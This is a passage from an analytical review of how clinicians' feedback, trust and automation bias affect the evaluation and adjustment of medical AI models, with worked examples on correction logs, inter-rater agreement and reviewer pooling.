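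Clinicians' feedback includes both corrections and preferences. A breathing rate given as 42 instead of 24 is an error with one right answer. How many false discharge marks to accept in order to find more real discharges is a matter of preference, and staff at Hartford HealthCare expressed theirs when they asked for lower thresholds. On this account, asking clinicians how sensitive they want a model to be should harm their opinion of it less than asking them to correct its mistakes one by one.

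However, the experiments do not establish this explanation, because none of them varied subjectivity while keeping the task the same. The text program showed reasons for its answers and the face system did not, which could also explain the contrast. Feedback had no significant effect on trust in any of the three experiments, so there is no difference in trust between the tasks that needs explaining. The tasks did differ in whether estimates of accuracy rose or fell over time, but with text they rose even among people who gave no feedback, so feedback cannot have been the cause.

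After three rounds of reading the program's reasons, people thought it had become more accurate when it had not. A hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey would have wrongly recorded an improvement.

These participants reviewed the system's output and gave their opinion of it, but none had to decide whether to act on its answer. Their opinions measure trust but provide little evidence about reliance.

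### Dermatologists and a skin model

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, observed reliance more directly. They gave a concept bottleneck model, which lets users correct its intermediate findings, to 12 doctors (consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology). Each doctor diagnosed ten images of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model had correctly classified 88% of its test images but only 70% of these ten.

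For each image, participants saw the model's answer and its values for 22 findings, such as "plaque" and "scale". They could give feedback by moving the slider for any finding, and the model's answer updated at once. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model.

Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, making 93 changes to 32 of the 120 images. Participants agreed with the model's original answer on 81.8% of the images where they didn't move a slider (72 of 88) and 65.6% of the images where they did (21 of 32).

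Furby and colleagues interpret the lower agreement rate as a sign of better-judged trust. A person who agrees with a model more often than it is right must be accepting some wrong answers. If the model was correct on about 70% of the 88 images without interventions, participants must have accepted wrong answers on at least ten of them. Agreement of 65.6% does not imply that they accepted any wrong answers, and it is close to the model's true accuracy.

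But an agreement rate close to the model's accuracy does not make reliance appropriate. With two possible diagnoses, someone who agreed with a random 70% of this model's answers would be right only 58% of the time, which is worse than following it blindly. Dermatologists B and C in the earlier table both agreed with 66% of the model's answers. We can tell which of them the participants resembled only from the participants' accuracy, and the sliders made almost no difference to that. The seven people who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of their images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not.

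The participants also chose when to use the sliders. A dermatologist who thinks an image is benign has much more reason to investigate when the model's classification is malignant than when it is benign. If most participants used the sliders this way, disagreement led to the interventions, and the interventions did not cause the lower agreement. The model may also have made more mistakes on the 32 images that participants chose to explore.

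The result could also be due to chance, since the study had only 12 participants. The reported p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The calculation also appears to treat the 120 answers as independent, although answers from the same person are likely to be related. A stronger study would randomize for each image whether the sliders were available, and would record the dermatologist's diagnosis before showing the model's.

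The paper also reports that agreement with the model rose by almost 13 percentage points after interventions, from 65.6% to 78.1%, and treats this as growing trust. But the 78.1% counts a match with any answer the model gave while the participant was moving the sliders, so participants who changed the model's answer had more answers to match. Agreement with the model's final answer was 65.6%, the same as with its original answer.

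### What the participants understood

The sliders may have been more useful for learning about the model than for correcting it. Furby and colleagues classified 48 of the dermatology participants' 93 changes as corrections, in which someone moved a finding's slider once to a clear yes or no. In the other 45, participants moved the same slider several times or set it to an intermediate value, apparently to see what would happen.

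Only 14 of the dermatologists' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The values for the findings were generally as accurate as before or more so, but the diagnoses mostly did not improve and sometimes got worse. The model seems to have weighted the findings differently from the dermatologists. Even when a clinician describes the skin correctly, this model may not reach the right diagnosis.

Participants used the sliders less as the session went on. They may have learned how the model behaved, or the novelty may have worn off. Those who saw saliency maps made 11 changes, compared with 82 by those who did not, perhaps because they found answers to some of their questions in the maps.

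The overall score for how well the explanations had worked was 0.68 out of 1 among people who had used the sliders and 0.67 among those who had not. Slider users gave higher ratings for help with understanding causes (3.33 compared with 2.60 out of 5) but slightly lower ones for having understood the explanations (3.67 compared with 3.80). These differences mean little in a group this small, and all the ratings are opinions. Researchers could test understanding directly by showing clinicians a new image and asking them to predict the model's answer, or which finding would change it.

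### The same sliders in a card game

In a second study, Furby and colleagues recruited 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play blackjack with advice from a similar model. One version of the model chose the best move for about 99% of test hands and another for about 81%. Some players saw only the suggested move, others also saw the model's reading of the cards, and others could change that reading with sliders.

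In this study, players agreed with at least one of the model's suggestions 86.7% of the time when they had moved a slider and 77.1% when they had not. Their agreement with its original suggestion was nearly the same in both cases (76.7% and 77.1%), so the increase came after they had used the sliders to change the model's reading of the cards. Some players may have learned something and changed their minds. Others may have kept moving the sliders until the model suggested the move they already had in mind, which would also count as trust if trust is measured by agreement rate.

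Players with the more accurate model did best when they could see its reading of the cards but not change it. They chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion. Among players who had sliders but no saliency maps, those who used the sliders were right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.6% for those who did not. With the less accurate model, the sliders looked more useful, since players who used them were right 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who did not. Overall, using the sliders did not significantly improve accuracy, but showing the model's reading of the cards did (one-sided p = 0.042).

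Bogani and colleagues found something similar with fraudulent emails. People who saw the concepts did just as well whether or not they could change them. Much of the benefit of an adjustable model may come from seeing its intermediate findings. A hospital could show clinicians those findings without building any controls, which would also avoid the risk of clinicians adjusting the model until it agrees with them.

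### Showing the reasons

Clinicians say that explanations would increase their trust. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, a survey of 756 people working in the field, cardiologists' stated confidence in AI rose from 64% to 84% with explainability. The 7.8% of respondents with formal training in AI had almost six times the odds of reporting high trust in it for diagnosis, compared with other respondents. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to 25 times, and people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to seek training.

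The survey shows what clinicians expect of explanations, which may not match how they behave. In the dermatology study, participants who saw saliency maps agreed with the model about as often as those who didn't. Diagnoses were more accurate with the maps (81.7% compared with 75.0%), but with about six people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant.

Researchers at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel worked with the company MedINT to compare language models with trained human researchers on complex clinical questions. According to MedINT's *Clinical Evidence is Growing Rapidly* (2026), physicians' satisfaction with the models' answers did not correlate with the answers' accuracy or clinical appropriateness. Some answers cited studies that did not exist or were irrelevant to the question. MedINT sells software that helps clinicians verify sources, so it has an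 interest in this conclusion. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about hospitals' thumbs-up ratings, which may reward fluent answers even when they are wrong.

### Showing what the feedback changed

Transparency can also mean telling clinicians what happened to their feedback. Earlier research that Honeycutt and colleagues review found that people get frustrated when they cannot see how their input has affected a system. They can be more frustrated than if they had no way to give feedback. People are also more willing to contribute to a group when they know how it uses their contributions.

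The software can show the effect of a one-case adjustment immediately, as the sliders did, but the effect of a lasting adjustment is harder to see. Suppose the doctors on the invented ward complain about false sepsis alerts in March and the hospital raises the threshold in April. If they receive fewer alerts in May, they can't tell whether the new threshold or a healthier group of patients was responsible. They also can't see which patients would have triggered an alert under the old threshold.

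The hospital could apply the two thresholds to the same patients and show doctors the extra missed cases alongside the false alerts avoided. Some doctors might regret their request, but the comparison, unlike a message thanking them for their feedback, would give them a sound basis for the next one.

Without such a report, a lasting adjustment can worsen clinicians' understanding of the model. An experienced doctor on the ward will have learned roughly how often alerts are correct. After the change, an alert is more likely to be correct, and the absence of one is less reassuring. A doctor who did not ask for the change and has not heard about it will still interpret both as before.

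### Whether more trust is the right aim

Physicians may already trust AI about as much as they trust each other. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which physicians who teach internal medicine rated consultation advice from AI as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from AI or from a specialist.

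The equal adoption rates show that the label made little difference. Physicians who judged the advice on its content should have behaved this way, because a recommendation to repeat a troponin test is equally good from a cardiologist or a computer. But physicians who accepted any confident recommendation without checking it would have produced the same result. To find out whether the physicians relied on the advice appropriately, researchers would have to include some wrong recommendations and count how many the physicians rejected.

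Most of the advice from the early version of AI Consult in Kenya was sound, but some harmful recommendations ended up in clinicians' final notes. More trust could have led clinicians to accept more of the harmful recommendations, and less trust to ignore more of the good advice.

To find out whether a feedback loop has helped, a hospital should therefore count how often clinicians follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong, both before and after the change. This requires confirmed outcomes for a sample of patients, including some who triggered no alert. A trust questionnaire is much cheaper, but its score can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a doctor corrects several cases and discovers that the sepsis model tends to miss patients without a fever. She starts examining those patients herself, whatever score the model gives them, and still acts on alerts for everyone else. She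 would probably rate the model lower than she did a month earlier, although she now uses it better.

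## How automation bias weakens clinicians' corrections

A hospital learns of a model's error through feedback only if a clinician notices the error, disagrees with the output and records the disagreement. Suppose a language model gives bad advice in 100 cases. Doctors notice a problem in 60 of them. They reject the advice in 42 of those cases, and in the other 18 they decide that the software probably knows better. The ward is busy, so they record only 21 of the rejections. Each step has its own probability, given that the step before it happened:

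P(recorded correction) = P(notice) × P(disagree) × P(record) = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21.

The doctors succeed at least half the time at every step, yet the hospital hears about only a fifth of the errors. Rejecting the advice protects the current patient even if no one records it, so 42 patients benefit. Any lasting adjustment to the AI has to be based on the 21 errors the hospital hears about.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, weakens the first two steps. It can also make clinicians overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so no single set of probabilities will fit every hospital. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) notes that developers nevertheless expect physicians to review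 every output and take responsibility for it.

### Silence counted as agreement

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 100 are wrong, and doctors reject 21 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. The log then contains 21 rejections and 979 cases without an objection. An analyst who treats every case without an objection as correct will calculate an error rate of 2.1% instead of 10%.

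A correction memory can do more harm with the same data. It needs to store cases the model got right as well as those it got wrong, and the easiest way to collect the correct ones is to save every output that nobody rejected. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.30 for each of 100 patients who all have a certain disease, and the threshold for a positive result is 0.50. Doctors correct 21 of these cases to "positive", and the software saves the other 79 as confirmed negatives. The average stored label is 0.21. If the memory has a weight of 0.4, the next such patient gets a predicted risk of 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.26. Every correction the doctors made was right, but the memory has lowered the predicted risk for a patient who has the disease.

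### Wrong suggestions in experiments

Clinicians deferred to wrong computer readings long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted the computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of automation bias, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

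| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They may have done better with correct suggestions partly because those suggestions helped them, and a real product may be wrong less often than the 12 times in 40 used in the experiment. The radiologists were also responding to a supposed AI system, and they might work differently with one they know.

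Some of this deference has little to do with automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whether or not it had that label.

Wrong advice can also make doctors more confident. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing information that supposedly came from an AI. When this information was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. A doctor who has become more confident in a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to report an error.

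In a 2023 study using written patient cases, Jabbour and colleagues linked inaccurate AI predictions to incorrect diagnoses. A later study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), tested 259 clinicians from nine US states. They made separate yes-or-no decisions about treating patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. On conditions that the model usually got wrong, the clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing, when they saw its predictions.

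According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explaining a prediction does not consistently reduce automation bias, and it sometimes increases doctors' trust in wrong recommendations.

### How far advice moves an estimate

Clinicians often move part of the way towards an AI's output instead of accepting or rejecting it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but the researchers also found an automation bias rate of about 7%, measuring how often experts abandoned a correct assessment because of inaccurate advice.

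One common measure of this pull is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the software suggests 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the software's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence was greater under time pressure. Experts abandoned correct assessments no more often under time pressure than without it, but the answers they switched to were further from the truth.

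Moving halfway toward the software's estimate is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be better than either. But it hides part of the software's error when a hospital uses the final answer to judge the model. If the software said 60% and the true figure was 40%, it was wrong by 20 points, but comparing it with the pathologist's final answer of 50% would show an error of only 10.

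### Language models and trained physicians

Training physicians to be critical of language models does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

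Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors in some cases. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the altered cases was about 28 points.

Figures from studies that used a model's natural mistakes look much smaller. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians used language models to classify fatty deposits in the neck arteries from written reports. In 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), they were right without AI and wrong with it. With the better model, their most common mistake fell from 88 cases to 21. The 4.1% is a share of all readings, including those where the advice was good. It is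 therefore a better guide to the overall risk to patients than to the chance that a physician will catch a given error, which a hospital needs to know if it relies on feedback.

In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes reports that a 2026 preprint found physicians often made harmful decisions after receiving deliberately misleading advice and almost never detected the manipulation.

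### When outcomes contradict the software

Doctors usually find out later what happened to their patients, which should give them a second chance to notice an error. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups, so the classification was meaningless.

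| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

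In the first experiment, physicians who followed the classification saw results that seemed to confirm it. With these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover but only 14 of the others, simply because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare recovery among treated patients in the two groups.

Physicians in the second experiment did not have that excuse. About 21 patients in each group would recover with or without the drug. The average physician left 19 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated and could see that most of them recovered. Physicians still rated the useless drug as moderately effective, and as more effective in the group the AI had favoured.

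In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability significantly affected how they treated patients. Asking them how much they trusted the system would therefore not have identified those most likely to follow it.

The participants were online volunteers who said they were doctors, and they knew nothing about the disease. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the classification could have been reasonable given this uncertainty, particularly as nobody had told the participants whether the system was validated. Doctors on a real ward can compare an output with their medical knowledge and the patient's history. They also wait days or weeks for outcomes, and other treatments affect those outcomes too.

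### Harmful advice that reached the notes

Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues' November 2026 audit, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, cites the Kenyan review described earlier, in which 67 of 115 harmful recommendations from the early version of AI Consult reached the final notes. According to Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of the 67 in full and 42 in part. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result.

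Agweyu and colleagues contrast this 58% adoption rate with 22% for beneficial advice, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. The two rates do not measure quite the same thing, because the 22% appears to count only records in which the final notes reduced a risk (118 of the 547 whose first version contained one). Harmful advice only had to appear in the notes to count as adopted.

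Some of the errors may have been in the clinicians' notes before the tool responded. When the researchers re-examined the 37 recommendations that reviewers had called a major safety concern, they found that many were matters of judgement. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. In such cases, the tool confirmed the clinician's error. A feedback loop would miss these errors as well as those that clinicians adopt from the tool, because the clinician and the software agree in both cases.

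### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians in the same review also ignored good advice. In 362 records, they continued with a potentially harmful plan although the tool had offered helpful guidance. In a parallel study at the clinics, clinicians said they had lost confidence in the tool when its responses did not fit local conditions. They may have rejected some good advice because the tool had earlier suggested tests and drugs that the clinics did not have.

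Such rejections can add many false corrections to a log. In the earlier example, the model gave good advice in 900 cases and bad advice in 100. If doctors reject only 5% of the good advice, or 45 cases, and record half of those rejections, the log will contain about 22 false corrections and 21 true ones. A hospital that acted on a randomly chosen correction would then be slightly more likely than not to change something that worked.

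Clinicians often follow advice only in part. Agweyu and colleagues report that in the 1,000 red alerts that physicians reviewed in the later Kenyan trial, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified, so clinicians must have followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those. A log with only "accepted" and "rejected" as options would have hidden most of what the panel objected to.

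Clinicians can also be right to leave out correct advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their plans after seeing AI recommendations. Their adherence to evidence-based practice rose to 70.0%, and they made very few harmful changes. They often chose among the recommendations instead of adopting them all. A language model can list every textbook test, but a doctor has to consider the patient's time and money. The group was small, but its results are useful to consider alongside experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many the clinicians accept.

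### Lost skills and legal risk

Clinicians' ability to notice errors depends on skills they maintain by working without help. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who rely on language models for answers may become worse at listing possible diagnoses and recognising when a patient is deteriorating. It bases much of this warning on viewpoint papers and surveys, which report doctors' fears rather than measured losses of skill. The mammography experiment gives these fears some support. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. If this is because they spent years reading mammograms unaided, radiologists who train with AI from the beginning may not learn to resist wrong suggestions as well.

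A hospital could easily mistake deskilling among its doctors for an improvement in the model. If doctors' chance of noticing an error fell from 0.6 to 0.4, they would record 14 of the 100 errors instead of 21. The override rate would fall by a third even though the model had not changed.

Doctors who notice an error may still hesitate to reject the AI's output if a court could hold the rejection against them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments with mock juries by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues. In one invented case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Jurors sided with the plaintiff more often when an AI had flagged the abnormality (72.9% of the time in the first case and 78.7% in the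 second) than when it had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

In both cases the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so the results do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false flag. But a radiologist reading a scan does not know whether she or the AI is right. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. If a radiologist orders a scan because of a flag she believes is false, the record will look as if she agreed with the AI. If she overrides the flag, the record will show that she saw the warning and dismissed it, and this could also discourage her from recording her reasons.

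In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Depending on its wording, such a law might protect a doctor who followed bad advice but not one who reasonably rejected advice that turned out to be good. That would give doctors more reason to agree with the AI.

### Judging first

If doctors enter their own answer before they see the model's, the software can detect every disagreement by comparing the two, so nobody has to notice or report the error. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were right about 62% of the difficult decisions without AI. If they had entered their answers first, the software could have recorded a disagreement with roughly 62% of the wrong predictions, even if some clinicians then changed their minds.

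Having doctors judge each case before they see the model's answer can also reduce anchoring, and it avoids counting the model's evidence twice. It adds a little work to every case, including the great majority in which doctor and model agree. When they disagree, the doctor may be wrong and the model right, so someone still has to find out which answer was correct.

### Showing or hiding doubtful outputs

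Warning physicians about doubtful advice improved their diagnostic reasoning in at least one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged across three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than physicians who did not see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

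The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The lights also depend on the accuracy of the three models behind them. Errors that researchers planted may be easy for those models to detect. But if all three made the same mistake as the original model, a green light would make a doctor less likely to question it.

Hiding doubtful predictions can lead clinicians to leave patients untreated. Jabbour and colleagues gave some of their clinicians a version that withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but patients who needed treatment went without it significantly more often than when clinicians worked without AI, especially if the clinicians had not used AI in their work before. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that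 nothing was wrong, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The researchers also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital's software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would hide more correct ones and show more wrong ones.

### Requiring reasons and planting errors

Many systems ask clinicians for a reason when they reject an output but not when they accept it, which makes agreeing quicker. Compulsory boxes also seem to yield few real reasons, since users at the two Saudi hospitals typed meaningless text into them. If the extra work halved the chance that clinicians recorded a disagreement, the share of errors reported to the hospital would fall from 21% to 10.5%. Asking for a reason in a small random sample of cases, whether the clinician accepted or rejected the output, would remove the incentive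 to agree. None of the trials described here tested either approach.

A hospital can use planted test cases to measure the steps that don't appear in a log. It could take past cases with known outcomes, attach wrong outputs to some, and ask clinicians to work through the set away from patients, because planting false advice in live care would put patients at risk. Suppose clinicians reject and record 21% of the planted errors. If the ward's log contains 21 confirmed errors, the hospital can estimate the true number of errors as 21 / 0.21 = 100.

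The estimate is rough. If clinicians recorded 8 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would be about 22% to 61%. Clinicians who know they are taking a test will probably look harder than they do at the end of a night shift, and invented errors may be more obvious than real ones. Both effects would make the hospital underestimate how many errors it is missing.

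## Feedback that is inconsistent or unrepresentative

Feedback from clinicians who notice and report a model's errors can still mislead a hospital. Two clinicians may judge the same output differently. Those who respond may also have seen different patients from those who don't, or have had reasons to respond that the others lacked.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two doctors separately review the same 100 outputs and each flags 20 as wrong. They both flag ten of the same outputs and both accept 70, so they agree on 80%. But if each had flagged 20% at random, they would both have flagged 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and both accepted 64% (0.8 × 0.8), and so agreed on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond chance:

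kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value is low here because most of the doctors' agreement is about outputs that need no action. Of the 30 outputs that at least one doctor flagged, they agreed on only ten. Kappa also depends on how often people flag outputs. If each doctor had flagged half of the outputs, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

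### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, examined what happens when models learn from doctors who disagree. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability), using six values such as heart rate and adrenaline dose. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another database. Half the records came from patients about to leave intensive care alive and half from patients about to die there.

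Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less about patients who were about to leave than about those about to die. One consultant had rated six of the 60 cases E and two C, while another had rated one E and 22 C. Their models reproduced the difference, with the first rating 11.2% of the new records E and the second 1.5%.

A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254. One trained on the majority vote of only those consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well scored 0.438. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that hospitals should check how consistently each expert applies a rule before pooling their answers, but a doctor can consistently apply a wrong rule. Neither model was usable, because a model that rated every patient A would have scored 0.5 on this test. The consultants had also judged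 how ill patients were, not whether they would leave or die within the hour.

More recent evidence also shows low agreement. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, five emergency specialists and five residents checked ECGs for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.399 for the specialists and 0.086 for the residents, whose agreement was compatible with chance (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.211). Five runs of ChatGPT on the same recordings agreed with one another about as well as the specialists did (0.494), but that consistency does not show that the answers were correct.

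### Errors and differences in practice

Doctors can disagree with a model without either being wrong. In the randomised trial *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, researchers emailed physicians when software detected that a patient's cancer was progressing, and asked whether the patient was likely to change treatment soon. Physicians disagreed with the software in 44 of 254 replies. The researchers checked those cases and found only one clear false positive. In 27, the scans showed a mixed response or slow or uncertain progression, and in three the patient seemed too ill to start a new treatment. If a correction memory had stored all 44 replies as errors, most of them would actually have been treatment decisions.

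Clinicians also differ in what they want from an alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with 15 clinicians from one hospital service in Boston. One often disagreed with the sepsis flag and did not think it had ever helped them catch a new case. Another would tolerate false alarms for serious conditions. These two could agree on every patient's diagnosis and still want different alert thresholds, because they weigh a missed case against a false alarm differently.

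Clinicians sometimes disagree about which output is better because the outputs are similarly good. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), mental health experts compared two versions of AI-written feedback for therapists. They did not reliably agree on which was better, but they rated both highly, with average clarity scores of 4.40 and 4.31 out of 5. A hospital choosing between two such prompts could use the cheaper one.

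Asking separate questions can help to distinguish these situations. Later tests may confirm the answer to "Did this patient have sepsis?", while "Would you have wanted this alert?" asks for a preference. A hospital can also show reviewers some cases twice, months apart. A doctor who accepts an output the first time and rejects the identical one the second time is probably not expressing a settled view of good practice. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* warns that overrides can vary between users and for the same user over time, which leads to uneven performance in difficult cases.

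### Pooling and adjudication

For questions with a right answer, several reviewers usually do better than one. Suppose three reviewers each judge 80% of outputs correctly and err independently. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Chen and Verghese (2020), in *Planning for the Known Unknown*, apply this principle, Condorcet's jury theorem, to second opinions in medicine.

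The gain shrinks if the reviewers make the same mistake, for example because the same blood test misleads them all. In this table, each reviewer is still right 80% of the time, and any mistakes they do not share are independent.

| Outputs on which all three make the same mistake | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 89.6% |
| 10% | 86.9% |
| 15% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 80.0% |

With five independent reviewers, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time. But if all reviewers made the same mistake on 10% of outputs, the majority could be right at most 90% of the time, however many reviewers there were.

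Voting also lowers accuracy when most reviewers are wrong. In the mammography experiment described earlier, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of images correctly after seeing a wrong suggestion. If three of them had voted independently, at least two would have been right about 10% of the time. This is another reason for reviewers to answer before they see the model's output. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* also found that agreement among physicians rose with AI assistance, and such agreement can come from the advice itself.

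Adjudication saves work by asking a third person to decide only when the first two disagree. If all three are independent and 80% accurate, overall accuracy is the same 89.6%, but the third person reads only 32% of the outputs. An adjudicator who settled 90% of the disputes correctly would raise overall accuracy to 92.8%. In 4% of cases the first two reviewers agree on the wrong answer, so the adjudicator never sees them. Disputed cases also tend to be hard, so a senior doctor who is right 90% of the time overall may do worse on these.

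A hospital could instead give better reviewers more weight. If reviewers' mistakes are independent, the best weight for a reviewer with accuracy *a* is ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)). Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two are right 70% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, so the first always outvotes the other two. A simple majority would be right 86.8% of the time, less often than the best reviewer alone. Accuracy is hard to measure, though, because it takes many cases with confirmed answers to tell a 90% reviewer from an 80% one.

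Whichever method a hospital chooses, it should keep each reviewer's answers. Suppose reviewers of the invented ward's 135 alerts agree that 32 were correct and 85 were false, but disagree about the other 18. The positive predictive value is then between 23.7% (32 of 135) and 37.0% (50 of 135). If a new threshold makes sense at both ends of that range, the hospital can adopt it without settling the dispute. A single figure based on majority votes would not show how much the decision depended on the disputed alerts.

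### Patients without an alert

Even perfect agreement about the 135 alerts would leave out the ten patients with sepsis whom the system missed, so feedback focuses on false positives. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists particularly wanted to flag recurring false positives, such as nipple shadows or electrocardiogram leads that software mistakes for disease.

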